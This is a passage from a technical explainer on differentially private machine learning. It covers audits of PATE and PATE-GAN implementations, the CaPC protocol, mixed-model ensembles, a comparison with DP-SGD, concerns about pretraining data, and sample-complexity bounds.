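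The audit also suggests that PATE's reported epsilons are too high. Chadha and colleagues calculated the exact Rényi privacy loss for the pairs of vote counts their attacks produced. In every test of PATE, CaPC and PromptPATE, it was lower than the loss given by PATE's data-dependent formula. Turning this into a tighter general guarantee would require checking every possible pair of neighbouring vote counts, which they considered impractical with their method.

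A small measured leak does not prove the true leak is small. Chadha and colleagues tried to find records they could plant to change a teacher's vote on many queries at once, but simple mislabelled records worked just as well. They warn that developers could use their results to justify settings that stop these attacks but fail against better ones.

### PATE-GAN and its public code

PATE-GAN, which James Jordon, Jinsung Yoon and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2019, uses noisy votes to produce synthetic data. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator trains on real records. PATE-GAN splits the real records among several teacher discriminators, which vote on whether each generated record looks real. A student discriminator trains only on generated records and the noisy votes, and the generator trains against the student. Training the generator is therefore post-processing, and the developer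 needs no public data.

Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, examined six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them by members of the original team. They trained classifiers on synthetic data generated at an epsilon of 1 and measured their AUC on real data. On average over four datasets, the improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) was 25% to 77% smaller than the PATE-GAN paper had reported.

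The team's first public version came close to the published results only when Ganev and colleagues gave it the exact number of training records in each class. On a set of credit card transactions, 0.17% of them fraudulent, this raised the AUC from 0.500 to 0.876, compared with 0.874 in the paper. But the class counts are taken from the private data without added noise, and the reported epsilon does not account for their use.

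Ganev and colleagues found 19 privacy violations in the six implementations. Many concerned the split itself:

- Two implementations, including the first public version, had no teachers at all, only one discriminator that saw every record.
- One trained every teacher on the same partition because of an indexing error.
- One drew new samples in each round, so every teacher eventually saw all the data.

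Only two of the six implementations, from Borealis AI and the SmartNoise library, divided the records correctly. In the other four, one record could influence everything the discriminators learned, so it was no longer limited to changing one vote. Four of the six also read the minimum and maximum of each column directly from the private data.

Another error comes from the PATE-GAN paper, which defines its parameter as the noise scale but substitutes it for g in PATE's formulas, where the noise scale is 1/g. One implementation follows the paper literally. This makes no difference at the default value of 1, because the noise scale is then 1 under either definition. At 0.001, the value Ganev and colleagues used in their tests, the code adds noise of about a thousandth of a vote but calculates epsilon as if the noise were a thousand votes.

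Ganev and colleagues then audited all six implementations at a nominal epsilon of 1, using only the synthetic data. One test used an artificial dataset of four identical records, with or without a fifth that was very different. The other used medical records from 858 women screened for cervical cancer, and the target was one unusual patient. In both tests, every implementation leaked far more than an epsilon of 1 allows.

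Coding errors explain most of these failures, but not the one in SmartNoise. SmartNoise divided the data correctly, and its only listed violation was a missing logarithm that made the calculated epsilon too high, which should have stopped training early and reduced the leak. Ganev and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that the cause lies in the differences between PATE-GAN's privacy analysis and PATE's. That would be a flaw in the adapted method and not just in its code.

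They reported the problems to the developers in June 2024, but by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them. Two of the affected libraries, including SmartNoise's synthetic data package, were each averaging more than 4,500 downloads a month.

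## Can each party use a different kind of model?

Each party can use any kind of model without weakening the privacy guarantee. One hospital can train a decision tree and another a neural network, because the guarantee depends on which records each teacher is trained on, not how it is trained. Accuracy is less certain, especially when the parties' data differ or when there are only a few parties.

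### Why the kind of model does not affect privacy

The privacy proof for a noisy vote allows for any change in one teacher's vote, so it holds whether that teacher is a decision tree, a neural network or a list of rules that a doctor wrote by hand. The proof by Hamm and colleagues also holds whatever classifier each party trains.

A hospital can also try several algorithms on its own patients' data and keep the best one. Its vote still depends only on its own data, so one patient's record can change at most one vote. But if the hospitals compare results and all switch to the algorithm that did best overall, one patient's record can influence every teacher. The privacy guarantee then fails unless they also choose the algorithm with a differentially private method.

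The privacy guarantee does not make the votes accurate. If 60 of 100 hospitals choose a learner that cannot recognise small tumours, the majority vote will miss them, even though epsilon is the same as for an ensemble of good models. Mixing model types could also improve accuracy, because different learners tend to make different mistakes and a vote corrects mistakes that few teachers share.

Few experiments have tested this. Hamm and colleagues proved their result for ensembles that mix types of classifier, but tested only logistic regression. Papernot and colleagues used neural networks for images and random forests for census records, but never both in one ensemble.

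### Collecting votes with cryptography

Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *CaPC Learning*, did test a mixed ensemble. CaPC is a protocol for parties that want each other's opinion on difficult cases without sharing their data or models. For hospitals, it works as follows:

1. The querying hospital encrypts a scan with homomorphic encryption, which lets others compute on data they cannot read, and sends it to the other hospitals.
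2. Each answering hospital runs its own model on the encrypted scan. The result is an encrypted score for each label.
3. The answering hospital hides these scores behind random numbers and sends them back. The querying hospital can decrypt them but sees only the disguised scores.
4. The two hospitals find the label with the highest score using a garbled circuit, a method for computing a joint result from inputs that each side keeps secret. Neither learns the label. Each receives a random-looking share, and the two shares add up to the vote.
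5. Each answering hospital sends its share to a separate party, the privacy guardian, which adds up the shares and adds noise. The querying hospital adds up the shares it holds.
6. The guardian and the querying hospital use another garbled circuit to combine their totals and find the winner. Only the querying hospital learns it.

For example, a vote for "tumour" over "no tumour" is (1, 0). The two shares might be (583, −217) and (−582, 217), and neither reveals the vote by itself. The guardian must not collude with the querying hospital, because together they could reconstruct every vote before the noise is added. CaPC also assumes that everyone follows the rules, as does the protocol of Pathak and colleagues.

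Some designs don't need a trusted party to add the noise. In *SoK*, a survey of methods that combine cryptography with differential privacy, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) report that the most common approach is for each party to add a little noise. With 250 parties, each can add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5, which is too little to protect anyone alone but gives the total a standard deviation of 40. However, parties that collude can subtract their own noise, and if half of the 250 do so, the standard deviation falls to 28.

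Using cryptography also means that delta can't be exactly zero, because an attacker has a tiny chance of breaking the encryption. Capano and colleagues consider this chance negligible at typical settings, where it is about 2⁻¹²⁸.

In CaPC, each querying party retrains its own model on its own data plus the new labels, rather than training a shared student. The differential privacy guarantee covers the answering parties' data but not the querying party's, so a hospital that publishes its retrained model could expose its own patients' data.

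In the mixed test, Choquette-Choo and colleagues divided the SVHN house numbers evenly among 250 parties. A third of the parties used a VGG-7 neural network, a third used ResNet-8 and a third used ResNet-10. Three querying parties, one with each network, obtained about 550 labels each at an epsilon of 2. Their accuracy rose by an average of 2.64 percentage points, compared with 1.92 when every party used VGG-7.

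The parties therefore still learned from each other when they used different networks. The larger gain is only weak evidence that mixing networks helps, because a less accurate model has more room to improve. All three networks are convolutional, meaning they scan images for local patterns in much the same way, so the test does not show how well a decision tree and a neural network would work together.

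Encryption makes running a model much slower. Running a small network on one encrypted image took 14 seconds at the lowest security setting, while the remaining steps took a fraction of a second. High security settings can make the computation up to 1,000 times slower than without encryption.

Each party also needs software that can run its kind of model on encrypted data. The CaPC implementation used a library for neural networks, so a hospital with a decision tree would need a different one. The neural network library also reveals some details of a model's design, such as its activation functions.

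### When the parties' data differ

Different models and different data can both make teachers disagree. Differences in data are often more harmful, because they can make many teachers wrong in the same way. No model will learn to diagnose a rare disease from the records of a hospital that has never treated it. If only 25 of 250 hospitals have seen the disease, the correct diagnosis gets about 25 votes and loses even without noise.

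Smaller differences in the parties' data narrow the vote gap. In the earlier example with Laplace noise of scale 20, a vote of 200 to 50 gave the runner-up a 0.13% chance of winning. If differences in data change the vote to 140 to 110, that chance rises to 20%, and releasing the label also uses more of the privacy budget. The confident aggregator can withhold the label when a vote is close, but the student then gets few labeled examples of the cases on which the parties differ.

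Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, measured how much differing data can hurt federated distillation. This is the method that Shi and colleagues attacked, and it adds no privacy noise. Twenty participants classified CIFAR-10 photographs. When each had private examples of nine of the ten classes, simple averaging of their predictions led to an average accuracy of 75.4%. When each had only two classes, accuracy was 21.7%.

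One remedy is to rely more on participants for images that resemble their own data. Each participant builds a statistical description of its model's outputs on some of its own data. If the model's outputs for a public image look unusual by comparison, the server gives that participant's prediction less weight. This method raised accuracy from 21.7% to 39.5% with two classes per participant, and from 41.9% to 59.4% with three. With nine classes, it was slightly less accurate than simple averaging.

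Weights that depend on which participants recognise an image are hard to combine with differential privacy. In a simple average of 20 predictions, each participant has a weight of 1/20. If only one participant recognises an image, its weight can approach 1, and its private data can determine almost the whole answer. The weights also depend on private data. A differentially private version would have to cap the weights and account for what they reveal.

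When a class is rare rather than absent, collaboration can help a lot. Choquette-Choo and colleagues removed 80% of the horse, ship and truck images from the CIFAR-10 training data. CaPC then raised balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, by up to 9.94 percentage points. Asking about randomly chosen images produced most of this gain, and choosing the images more carefully added only 0.8 points. However, their main CIFAR-10 tests used an epsilon of 20, which guarantees almost no privacy.

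### Too few parties

Noisy voting is reliable only with many voters. Suppose three hospitals vote on whether a scan shows a tumour, with the same Laplace noise of scale 20. Even if all three agree, the gap is only 3 votes, and the noise reverses their decision 46% of the time.

Reducing the noise uses up the privacy budget quickly. To reverse a unanimous decision only 5% of the time, the hospitals need a noise scale of about 0.9, which gives an epsilon of 2.2 per label. By simple addition, the total epsilon for 100 labels would be 220.

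No other way of randomising the vote avoids this problem. Suppose a method gives the unanimous answer at least 95% of the time, whether all three hospitals vote yes or all three vote no. It then answers "yes" at least 95% of the time in the first case and at most 5% in the second. The two cases differ in the data of three hospitals, so with δ = 0, group privacy requires e^(3ε) to be at least 95/5 = 19, which means ε is at least 0.98 per label.

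With more parties, CaPC improved accuracy more and at a lower epsilon. For a fixed amount of SVHN data, the average gain in accuracy was 0.62 percentage points with 150 parties at an epsilon of 3.50, and 3.87 points with 400 parties at an epsilon of 1.91. The gain was larger partly because each of the 400 parties had less data and started with a weaker model.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest that a small group can create virtual parties by having each member split its records into disjoint parts and train a teacher on each. For example, three hospitals that train 80 teachers each have 240 votes, enough to tolerate substantial noise.

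But this changes the unit of protection from the hospital to the patient. At a noise scale of 20, each label has an epsilon of 0.10 for a patient whose records are all in one part, and 8 for a hospital with 80 teachers. Virtual parties can therefore protect patients but not hide a hospital's whole contribution.

*CANAL* (Butt, Feng and Tian, 2026) uses a richer signal than votes. The task is segmentation, in which a model outlines something in an image, such as a polyp. Three hospitals each train a teacher on their own scans. A fourth hospital, which wants to train a student, supplies images that need no protection. For each image, the teachers compute internal features, arranged in channels.

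A trusted aggregator limits the length of each channel to 1, averages the three teachers' features and adds Gaussian noise once. The student learns to imitate the result. Changing one teacher moves the average by up to 2/3 in each channel, so the noise must still be large. CANAL limits the damage in two ways:

- It releases only the 10% of channels that matter most for the task.
- It gives the more important of these channels less noise. The standard deviation is proportional to importance^(−1/4), so a channel that is 16 times as important gets half as much noise.

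The importance scores and the clipping limits depend on private data, so CANAL spends 15% of the privacy budget on releasing them with noise.

At a reported epsilon of 1, the students' Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines, were 61% for breast ultrasound, 71% for colonoscopy and 83% for skin images. These were 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points higher than with equal noise in every channel. In each test, the three "hospitals" were parts of one dataset. The student also trains on correct outlines of its own images, and Butt and colleagues did not report results for a student without teachers, so it is unclear how much the teachers contributed.

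The reported epsilon is probably too low because Butt and colleagues count only one release per patient. A scan in a teacher's training data can affect that teacher's features for every image the student supplies, so the privacy losses should add up across images. With 500 images, the paper's conversion formula would turn an epsilon of 1 into about 29.

CANAL also can't combine different kinds of models, because it averages features channel by channel, which requires teachers with the same layout. Even with the same layout, two separately trained networks may use the same channel for different patterns.

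### Unequal votes and privacy budgets

Equal votes can seem unfair when one hospital has a million records and another has a thousand. The larger hospital could have more votes, but its patients would then have weaker protection. If a teacher's vote counts w times, changing one of its records can move w votes from one label to another. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the Rényi cost of each label at order r is

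w² × r/σ².

Doubling a teacher's weight quadruples the privacy loss for the people in its data. Weights based on dataset size or accuracy could also reveal private information.

Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Individualized PATE*, use this relationship to give people different levels of protection. In standard PATE, the teachers must stop labelling when they reach the strictest person's privacy budget, even if everyone else would accept a higher epsilon. The paper describes three alternatives:

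- **Weighting** puts people with the same budget in the same teachers and gives more weight to teachers with larger budgets.
- **Upsampling** copies the records of people with larger budgets to several teachers. As with weighting, the privacy cost grows with the square of the number of votes a record can change.
- **Vanishing** leaves teachers with smaller budgets out of some votes. A teacher that takes part in half the votes has half the total cost.

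When teachers' votes are weighted, the average weight stays at 1. If half the teachers have a weight of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, the worst-case privacy loss per label is 2.25 times the unweighted amount for the first group and 0.25 times for the second. The second group, which has the stricter privacy requirement, can therefore take part in four times as many votes as it could without weighting, for the same total privacy loss.

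Weighting suits separate hospitals because each can keep its own data. If a hospital's patients want different levels of protection, it must either apply the strictest level to all of them or train a separate teacher for each group. Upsampling requires someone to pool the data. Vanishing generally gave poor results. Mühl and colleagues suspect this is because fewer teachers vote each time.

In one MNIST test, half the records had a budget of 0.69 and half had a budget of 2.08. Standard PATE produced 257 labels before it reached the lower budget, and its student was 88.7% accurate. Weighting produced 890 labels, and its student was 94.7% accurate.

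Upsampling was less reliable than weighting. It produced fewer labels than standard PATE in three of the nine budget combinations in this set of tests, although Mühl and colleagues write that both methods consistently beat standard PATE. In two other MNIST tests, each with three budget levels, upsampling produced more than twice as many labels as standard PATE. It matched weighting in one of those tests but produced about half as many labels as weighting in the other.

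Unequal budgets can also bias the student toward people who accept less privacy. About a quarter of the people in the Adult census data have high incomes. When everyone had a budget of 0.69, the student correctly classified 25% of high earners and 98% of the others. When Mühl and colleagues raised the budget of all high earners to 2.77 and used upsampling, these figures became 84% and 74%. This helped a group that the original student often misclassified, but a different pattern of privacy preferences could hurt such a group.

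Mühl and colleagues recommend that people choose between levels such as "high" and "low" instead of picking an epsilon. A regulator or ethics committee would set the epsilon for each level and make sure even the lowest level offers real protection.

### Mixed models without a privacy guarantee

Federated distillation, like voting, allows participants to use different kinds of model because they share predictions instead of parameters. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes distillation as the typical way to transfer knowledge between participants with different architectures or data. It can also greatly reduce communication. In a text classification test by Kovalchuk and colleagues, each participant sent about 2 MB of predictions, compared with 172 MB for a method that shares model updates.

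The method of Kovalchuk and colleagues lets each party use a different architecture, although their experiments used the same one for all participants in each test. The method adds no noise to the predictions, and keeping data and models with their owners does not provide differential privacy.

*Towards a Larger Model via One-Shot Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Client Models* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2025) introduced FedOL, which also adds no noise. Each participant chooses a model that its device can run and sends the model's predictions on public examples to a server only once. The server trains a larger model on these predictions, starting with the most confident and gradually including less certain ones. It never receives the private data or the participants' models, but Shi and colleagues' attacks, described earlier, needed only predictions.

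A developer could add noise to the combined predictions, but each additional round would weaken the privacy guarantee. In the text test, the participants shared predictions on 2,000 public texts in each of 25 rounds, which produced 50,000 combined answers. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 40 to each sum of predictions would still give a worst-case epsilon of about 69 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. That much noise would also overwhelm the predictions, because there were only 20 participants. FedOL's single round would avoid the repeated releases, but it would still need enough participants for their combined predictions to stand out from the noise.

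## How does a single privately trained model differ?

A developer can train one model on all the data and apply the privacy protection during training, instead of training many models and protecting their combined answers. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Earlier researchers had used versions of it for simpler models, and Abadi, McMahan and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016).

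Older methods add noise only once. Output perturbation, which Hamm and colleagues used, adds it to the finished weights. Objective perturbation adds it before training starts. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (Van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) describes a version that adds an extra penalty on large weights and the term (b·w)/n to the function that training minimises, where b is a random vector, w the weights and n the number of records. The (b·w)/n term tilts the function in a random direction, which moves its minimum. Ponomareva and colleagues report that such methods can reach an epsilon of 1 or less with little loss of accuracy. But these methods generally need a convex loss and an exact minimum, which rules out neural networks. DP-SGD instead limits each record's influence on each update.

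### One update, step by step

A gradient lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. Ordinary training repeatedly averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

1. Pick a random batch, including each record independently with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example separately.
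3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, currently (2, 1), C and σ are both 1, and the batch contains three examples.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
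|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, −0.6). If the noise is (0.5, −0.7), the noisy sum is (1.4, −1.3), and dividing by an expected batch size of 3 gives (0.47, −0.43). With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are (1.95, 1.04).

Removing the first example would change the clipped sum by a vector of length 1. No example can change it by more, so the sensitivity is C for any network. Clipping also distorts the update. The original gradients sum to (3.3, 1.6), so without clipping or noise the second weight would have fallen instead of rising.

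The noise in this example is about as large as the sum it is added to. But it does not grow with the batch size, so it matters much less in a batch of 600, the size that Abadi and colleagues used for MNIST.

### Why random batches lower the privacy cost

A record cannot affect an update if it is not in the batch, and an attacker does not know which batches included it. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves that if one update is ε-differentially private for the records in its batch, random sampling reduces its epsilon to

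log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

Suppose an update produces some result with probability a when Alice's record is absent from the data. If her record is present, it stays out of the batch with probability 1 − q, in which case the result still has probability a. It enters the batch with probability q, in which case the result has probability at most e^ε × a. The overall probability of the result is therefore at most (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) × a.

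When q is 1%, sampling reduces an epsilon of 1 to 0.017, a factor of almost 60, but reduces an epsilon of 5 only to 0.91. Sampling therefore helps most when each update is already fairly private.

Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which works much like Rényi accounting, to add up the privacy loss from all the updates. With q at 1%, σ at 4 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, it gives an epsilon of 1.26 after 10,000 updates, compared with 9.34 under advanced composition. If the developer instead split the data into 100 fixed batches and went through them 100 times, each record would still take part in 100 updates. But there would be no uncertainty about which ones, so Rényi accounting would give an epsilon of 15.1.

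In practice, the main benefit of sampling is that it reduces the computation needed for training. A developer could instead use the whole dataset in every update and make σ 100 times larger. The noise would be equally large relative to the number of examples, and epsilon would be 1.23, almost the same as with sampling, but each update would process 100 times as many examples.

The privacy gain from sampling applies only if the batches are random. Abadi and colleagues assume independent sampling in their proof, but note that in practice developers shuffle the data and cut it into batches for efficiency. Ponomareva and colleagues say that developers commonly shuffle the data but report the epsilon for sampling, which is inaccurate because the known guarantees for shuffling are weaker. They suggest DP-FTRL as an alternative. It needs no random sampling, and it adds correlated noise to successive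 updates so that the noise partly cancels.

An ensemble with fixed partitions doesn't get this privacy benefit from sampling. Each record belongs to one teacher, which votes on every query, so q is 1. Assigning records to teachers at random does not change this, because whichever teacher gets Alice's record uses it for every query. The developer could let a random tenth of the teachers vote on each query, but the vote gap would also shrink to about a tenth. Keeping the answer equally reliable would require reducing the noise to a tenth, which would roughly cancel the benefit.

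Some methods related to PATE give up the fixed partition to benefit from sampling. According to *DPMLBench* (2023), Private-kNN draws a new random subset of the whole dataset for every query. This takes little computation because each vote comes from an individual record, whereas PATE would have to retrain its teachers each time. *An Ensemble Teacher-Student Learning Approach with Poisson Sub-sampling* (2022) trains teachers for speech recognition on random subsets that are larger than PATE's partitions. Several teachers can then train on the same record, so the privacy proof can no longer assume that each record affects at most one vote.

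### The two designs compared

The table compares DP-SGD with an ensemble that answers by noisy vote, as in PATE.

| | Ensemble with noisy votes | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Where noise enters | The vote counts, after the teachers have trained | The sum of gradients, at every update |
| What the developer may release | The student or a limited number of answers, but not the teachers, which may have memorised records | The model and all its earlier versions, because the proof covers every update |
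| Number of queries | Unlimited for a student; limited for the teachers, because each answer uses privacy budget | Unlimited, because answers are post-processing |
| Access to the training algorithm | Not needed, because the proof allows any change in one teacher | Needed, because the developer must clip each example's gradient |
| Auxiliary data | A student needs unlabelled examples like the ones it will meet | Not needed, though public data often helps |
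| Data for each model | About 1/M of the records, because teachers cannot share any | All the records |
| Computing cost | M models to train, store and run on every query | One model, but with separate gradients for each example and large batches |
| Effect of model size | None on the noise, which enters only the votes | More weights receive noise, so its total length grows |
| Protecting a whole party | No extra noise if one teacher holds all the party's data | The developer must clip the party's whole contribution to each update |
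| Removing or adding data | Only one teacher needs retraining, but the student needs new labels | The whole model needs further training or retraining |

Training 250 teachers doesn't necessarily take 250 times as much computation as training a single model. If each teacher trains on 1/250 of the data, one pass by all of them processes no more examples than one pass by a single model. But the developer may have to tune 250 models and must run all of them on each auxiliary example. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this prohibitive for language models that take days to train.

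DP-SGD is slow if the software computes gradients one example at a time. Ponomareva and colleagues cite slowdowns of orders of magnitude in some software, but only about 25% to 50% in better implementations. Large batches can add even more computation. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters that was trained entirely with DP-SGD. Each of its 100,000 updates used an average of about 518,000 text sequences, and training ran on 2,048 specialised chips.

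A developer can protect whole parties with DP-FedAvg. In each round, a separate copy of the model trains briefly on each participating party's data. The developer clips the total change in each copy's weights, sums the clipped changes and adds noise. Accuracy then depends on the number of parties, as it does in an ensemble.

Ordinary DP-SGD protects only single examples. VaultGemma's guarantee, an epsilon of at most 2, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. By group privacy, seven copies of a sequence have an epsilon of up to 14.

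Partitions also make it easier to delete data. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposes SISA, which splits the data among separate models and retrains only the affected model when someone asks to remove a record. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) reports a 4.63-fold speed-up over full retraining for eight removals from a set of retail records, but only a 1.36-fold speed-up for 39 removals from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. More partitions speed up removal but lower accuracy.

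Unlike SISA, PATE trains a student model, and after one teacher is retrained, the student's labels still come partly from that teacher's old version. Differential privacy limits the deleted record's influence on the student but does not remove it. Removing it completely requires new labels from the teachers, which adds to the privacy loss of everyone still in the data. Retraining a single model with DP-SGD also adds to their privacy loss.

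### Suitable public data and enough partitions

The main argument against ensembles is that many developers have neither suitable public data for a student nor enough private data to divide. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) observes that truly public records that closely resemble the private ones are rare in healthcare, finance and government. A clinic with 2,000 patients could give each of 250 teachers only eight patients' records.

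Ensembles can sometimes avoid the need for public data. A service that answers queries with noisy votes needs no auxiliary examples, because its users supply the inputs. Hamm and colleagues' method can protect private auxiliary examples by adding more noise, and PATE-GAN generates the examples it needs. The data may also already be partitioned. If hundreds of hospitals can neither pool their records nor arrange to train a single model together, the ensemble does not lose data that a single model could have used.

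Public data is also common in work on DP-SGD. Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 using a network whose convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, had been trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset that they treated as public. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend choosing a model's design and settings on similar public data when possible. But DP-SGD can work without public data, whereas PATE's student cannot learn without auxiliary examples. This makes DP-SGD the more natural choice for one organisation with a modest dataset and no similar examples to label. In *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a review of 74 studies, Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025) say that PATE generally does well when a student can learn partly from unlabelled data.

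### Changes to training and noise in every weight

One criticism of DP-SGD is that it interferes with the model's training. In their 2017 comparison of the two methods, Abadi and colleagues, who had worked on both, likened applying DP-SGD to "open-heart surgery". Batch normalisation, a common technique, adjusts each example's values using the rest of the batch. One record can then change the other examples' gradients, so clipping its own gradient no longer limits its influence. DP-SGD also doesn't apply to decision trees, because they do not train by gradient descent.

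Tuning is another difficulty, because every trial run on the private data uses some of the privacy budget, even if the developer discards the resulting model. An ensemble avoids this if each hospital tunes its teacher separately. The ensemble's protection is also easier to explain to people without mathematical training, which Abadi and colleagues say was one of the starting points for PATE.

The noise can be larger than the sum of the gradients. The MNIST model that Abadi and colleagues trained in 2016 had about 70,000 weights. For a network of that size, with 600 examples per batch and σ at 4, the noise vector has a length of about 1,060 × C, while the sum of the 600 clipped gradients has a length of at most 600 × C.

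This comparison makes the noise look worse than it is. The noise is spread evenly over 70,000 directions and has a standard deviation of only 4 × C in each. Gradients from similar examples point in similar directions and add up, while the noise from different updates partly cancels. In the 2016 experiments, Abadi and colleagues found that enlarging the network's hidden layer did not reduce accuracy at a fixed epsilon. They suggest that larger networks may tolerate noise better.

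The interference with training is also easier to manage now that standard software can handle the clipping and accounting for many networks. VaultGemma shows that DP-SGD can train a model with a billion weights, although Sinha and colleagues put the model's usefulness at roughly the level of non-private models from five years earlier. Ensembles keep their advantage for decision trees and other models without gradients.

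### Is data from the web public?

Many developers now start with a model pretrained on public data, often text or images from the web, and use DP-SGD only to adapt it to the private data. Pretraining can help an ensemble too. Every teacher can start from the same public model and learn its task from fewer private examples, so the same dataset can support more teachers. In PromptPATE, each teacher sees only one private example. The privacy proofs still hold because the starting model does not depend on the private data.

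Pretraining can greatly improve the accuracy of a differentially private model. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, compare results on ImageNet. A model without pretraining reached 39.2% accuracy at an epsilon of 8, while one pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at an epsilon of 1.

Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models private. People may put their contact details online so that readers of a research paper can reach them, without agreeing to their use in a model. Others may upload information about them without their knowledge. If the model reveals any of this information, the developer can only reply that it was not in the dataset the guarantee protected. Sinha and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning can create a "false sense of security", especially when anyone can download the model and probe it for memorised text. The same criticism applies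 to an ensemble whose teachers or student started from such a model.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the standard tests measure private learning. Researchers often pretrain a model on ImageNet and then adapt it privately to CIFAR-10, but every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so the model can already recognise those classes before it sees any "private" pictures. Sensitive data may resemble the pretraining data much less. On one medical image test, a large model trained on web data was 59.6% accurate without further training, slightly better than guessing.

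A recent experiment supports this concern. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of them too recent to be in its original training data. They asked it to write articles on those topics and used another model to check each claim against the real article. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at the stricter epsilon of 8, where the model showed no sign of having learned the new facts. Private fine-tuning did not measurably damage what the model already knew. A model that does well after private fine-tuning may therefore owe much of its knowledge to its original, unprotected training data.

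Pretraining can create a further privacy problem. The models that benefit most from it are often too large to run on a phone or laptop, so users have to send their private queries to a company's servers. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using large models to train smaller ones for particular tasks.

They also propose pretraining on carefully curated sources, such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use, but they leave open whether this would work as well as pretraining on the web. Sinha and colleagues instead protected the pretraining data when they trained VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues found that private pretraining increased false statements more than private fine-tuning did, although VaultGemma also had a much stricter epsilon and was smaller than the model they fine-tuned.

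## How much extra data does splitting require in theory?

An ensemble gives each teacher only a fraction of the data, so it needs more data in total than one model trained without privacy. For a single private answer, the increase can be as small as a factor of about 1/ε. For a student that can answer any number of queries, the factor also grows with the complexity of the task.

### Sample complexity and VC dimension

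A learner's sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a target error *a* with high probability. It depends on how flexible the learner's rules are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in a plane in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

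Without privacy, about d/a examples are enough in the realizable case, where some rule in the class is always right. If no rule is always right, for instance because some labels are wrong, the goal is to come within *a* of the best rule's error. That takes about d/a² examples, because errors in the labels make it hard to tell the best rule from a slightly worse one. These formulas, like most of those below, leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the number of examples needed grows but can't be used to calculate how many to collect.

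### The cost of one private answer

Dwork and Feldman asked how much data a system needs to answer one query privately. If some rule fits perfectly, their method trains

M = 6 ln(4/a)/ε

teachers, rounded up, on disjoint parts of the data and answers by soft majority vote. For an error of 5%, this is 27 teachers at an epsilon of 1 and 263 at an epsilon of 0.1. The number does not depend on d, so a complex task needs more data per teacher but no more teachers.

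The proof divides the permitted error, *a*, into two parts. Each teacher has an error of at most a/4. A third or more of the teachers can then be wrong on at most 3a/4 of cases, since otherwise their average error would exceed a/4. On every other case, the right label leads by at least M/3 votes, and the soft vote picks a wrong label with probability at most e^(−εM/6), which equals a/4. The total error is therefore at most *a*.

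Each teacher needs about d/a examples, so the ensemble needs about d/(εa). Dwork and Feldman also proved that no method can do much better, even if delta is as large as ε/3. Suppose the rules can label d cases in every possible way, and a coin flip decides the right label for each case. With fewer than d/(8ε) examples, a typical case appears in the data at most 1/(4ε) times. Reversing every label for that case should reverse the answer, but group privacy lets the probability of an answer change by a factor of only about e^(1/4), or 1.28. The lower limit also applies to a privately trained model, because its answers are private too.

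### Why noisy labels cost more

When no rule fits the data perfectly, equally accurate teachers can still disagree on many cases, so a majority vote may be less accurate than its members. Dwork and Feldman therefore average the teachers' 0-or-1 predictions, add Laplace noise, and answer "1" with the resulting probability. Each of the M teachers can change the average by at most 1/M, so keeping the error from the noise below a/2 takes 2/(εa) teachers. For an error of 1% at an epsilon of 1, that is 200 teachers, compared with 36 when a rule fits perfectly. Each teacher also needs about d/a² examples, so the total is about d/(εa³).

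Dagan and Feldman (2020), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, reduced the amount of data needed in two ways. Their simpler method uses a single rule instead of an ensemble. It uses a small random sample of the data to cut the class to a finite list of rules, then picks one with the exponential mechanism, which favours rules that fit the data well. It answers the query with that rule but reverses the answer with probability *a*. Each possible answer then has a probability of at least *a*, so if one record can change that probability by at most ε*a*, the probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + ε, which is less than e^ε.

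The other method also picks a rule privately, but uses it to relabel the data. Because the rule fits the new labels perfectly, the method can produce its answer with the ensemble designed for perfectly fitted labels, which needs less data.

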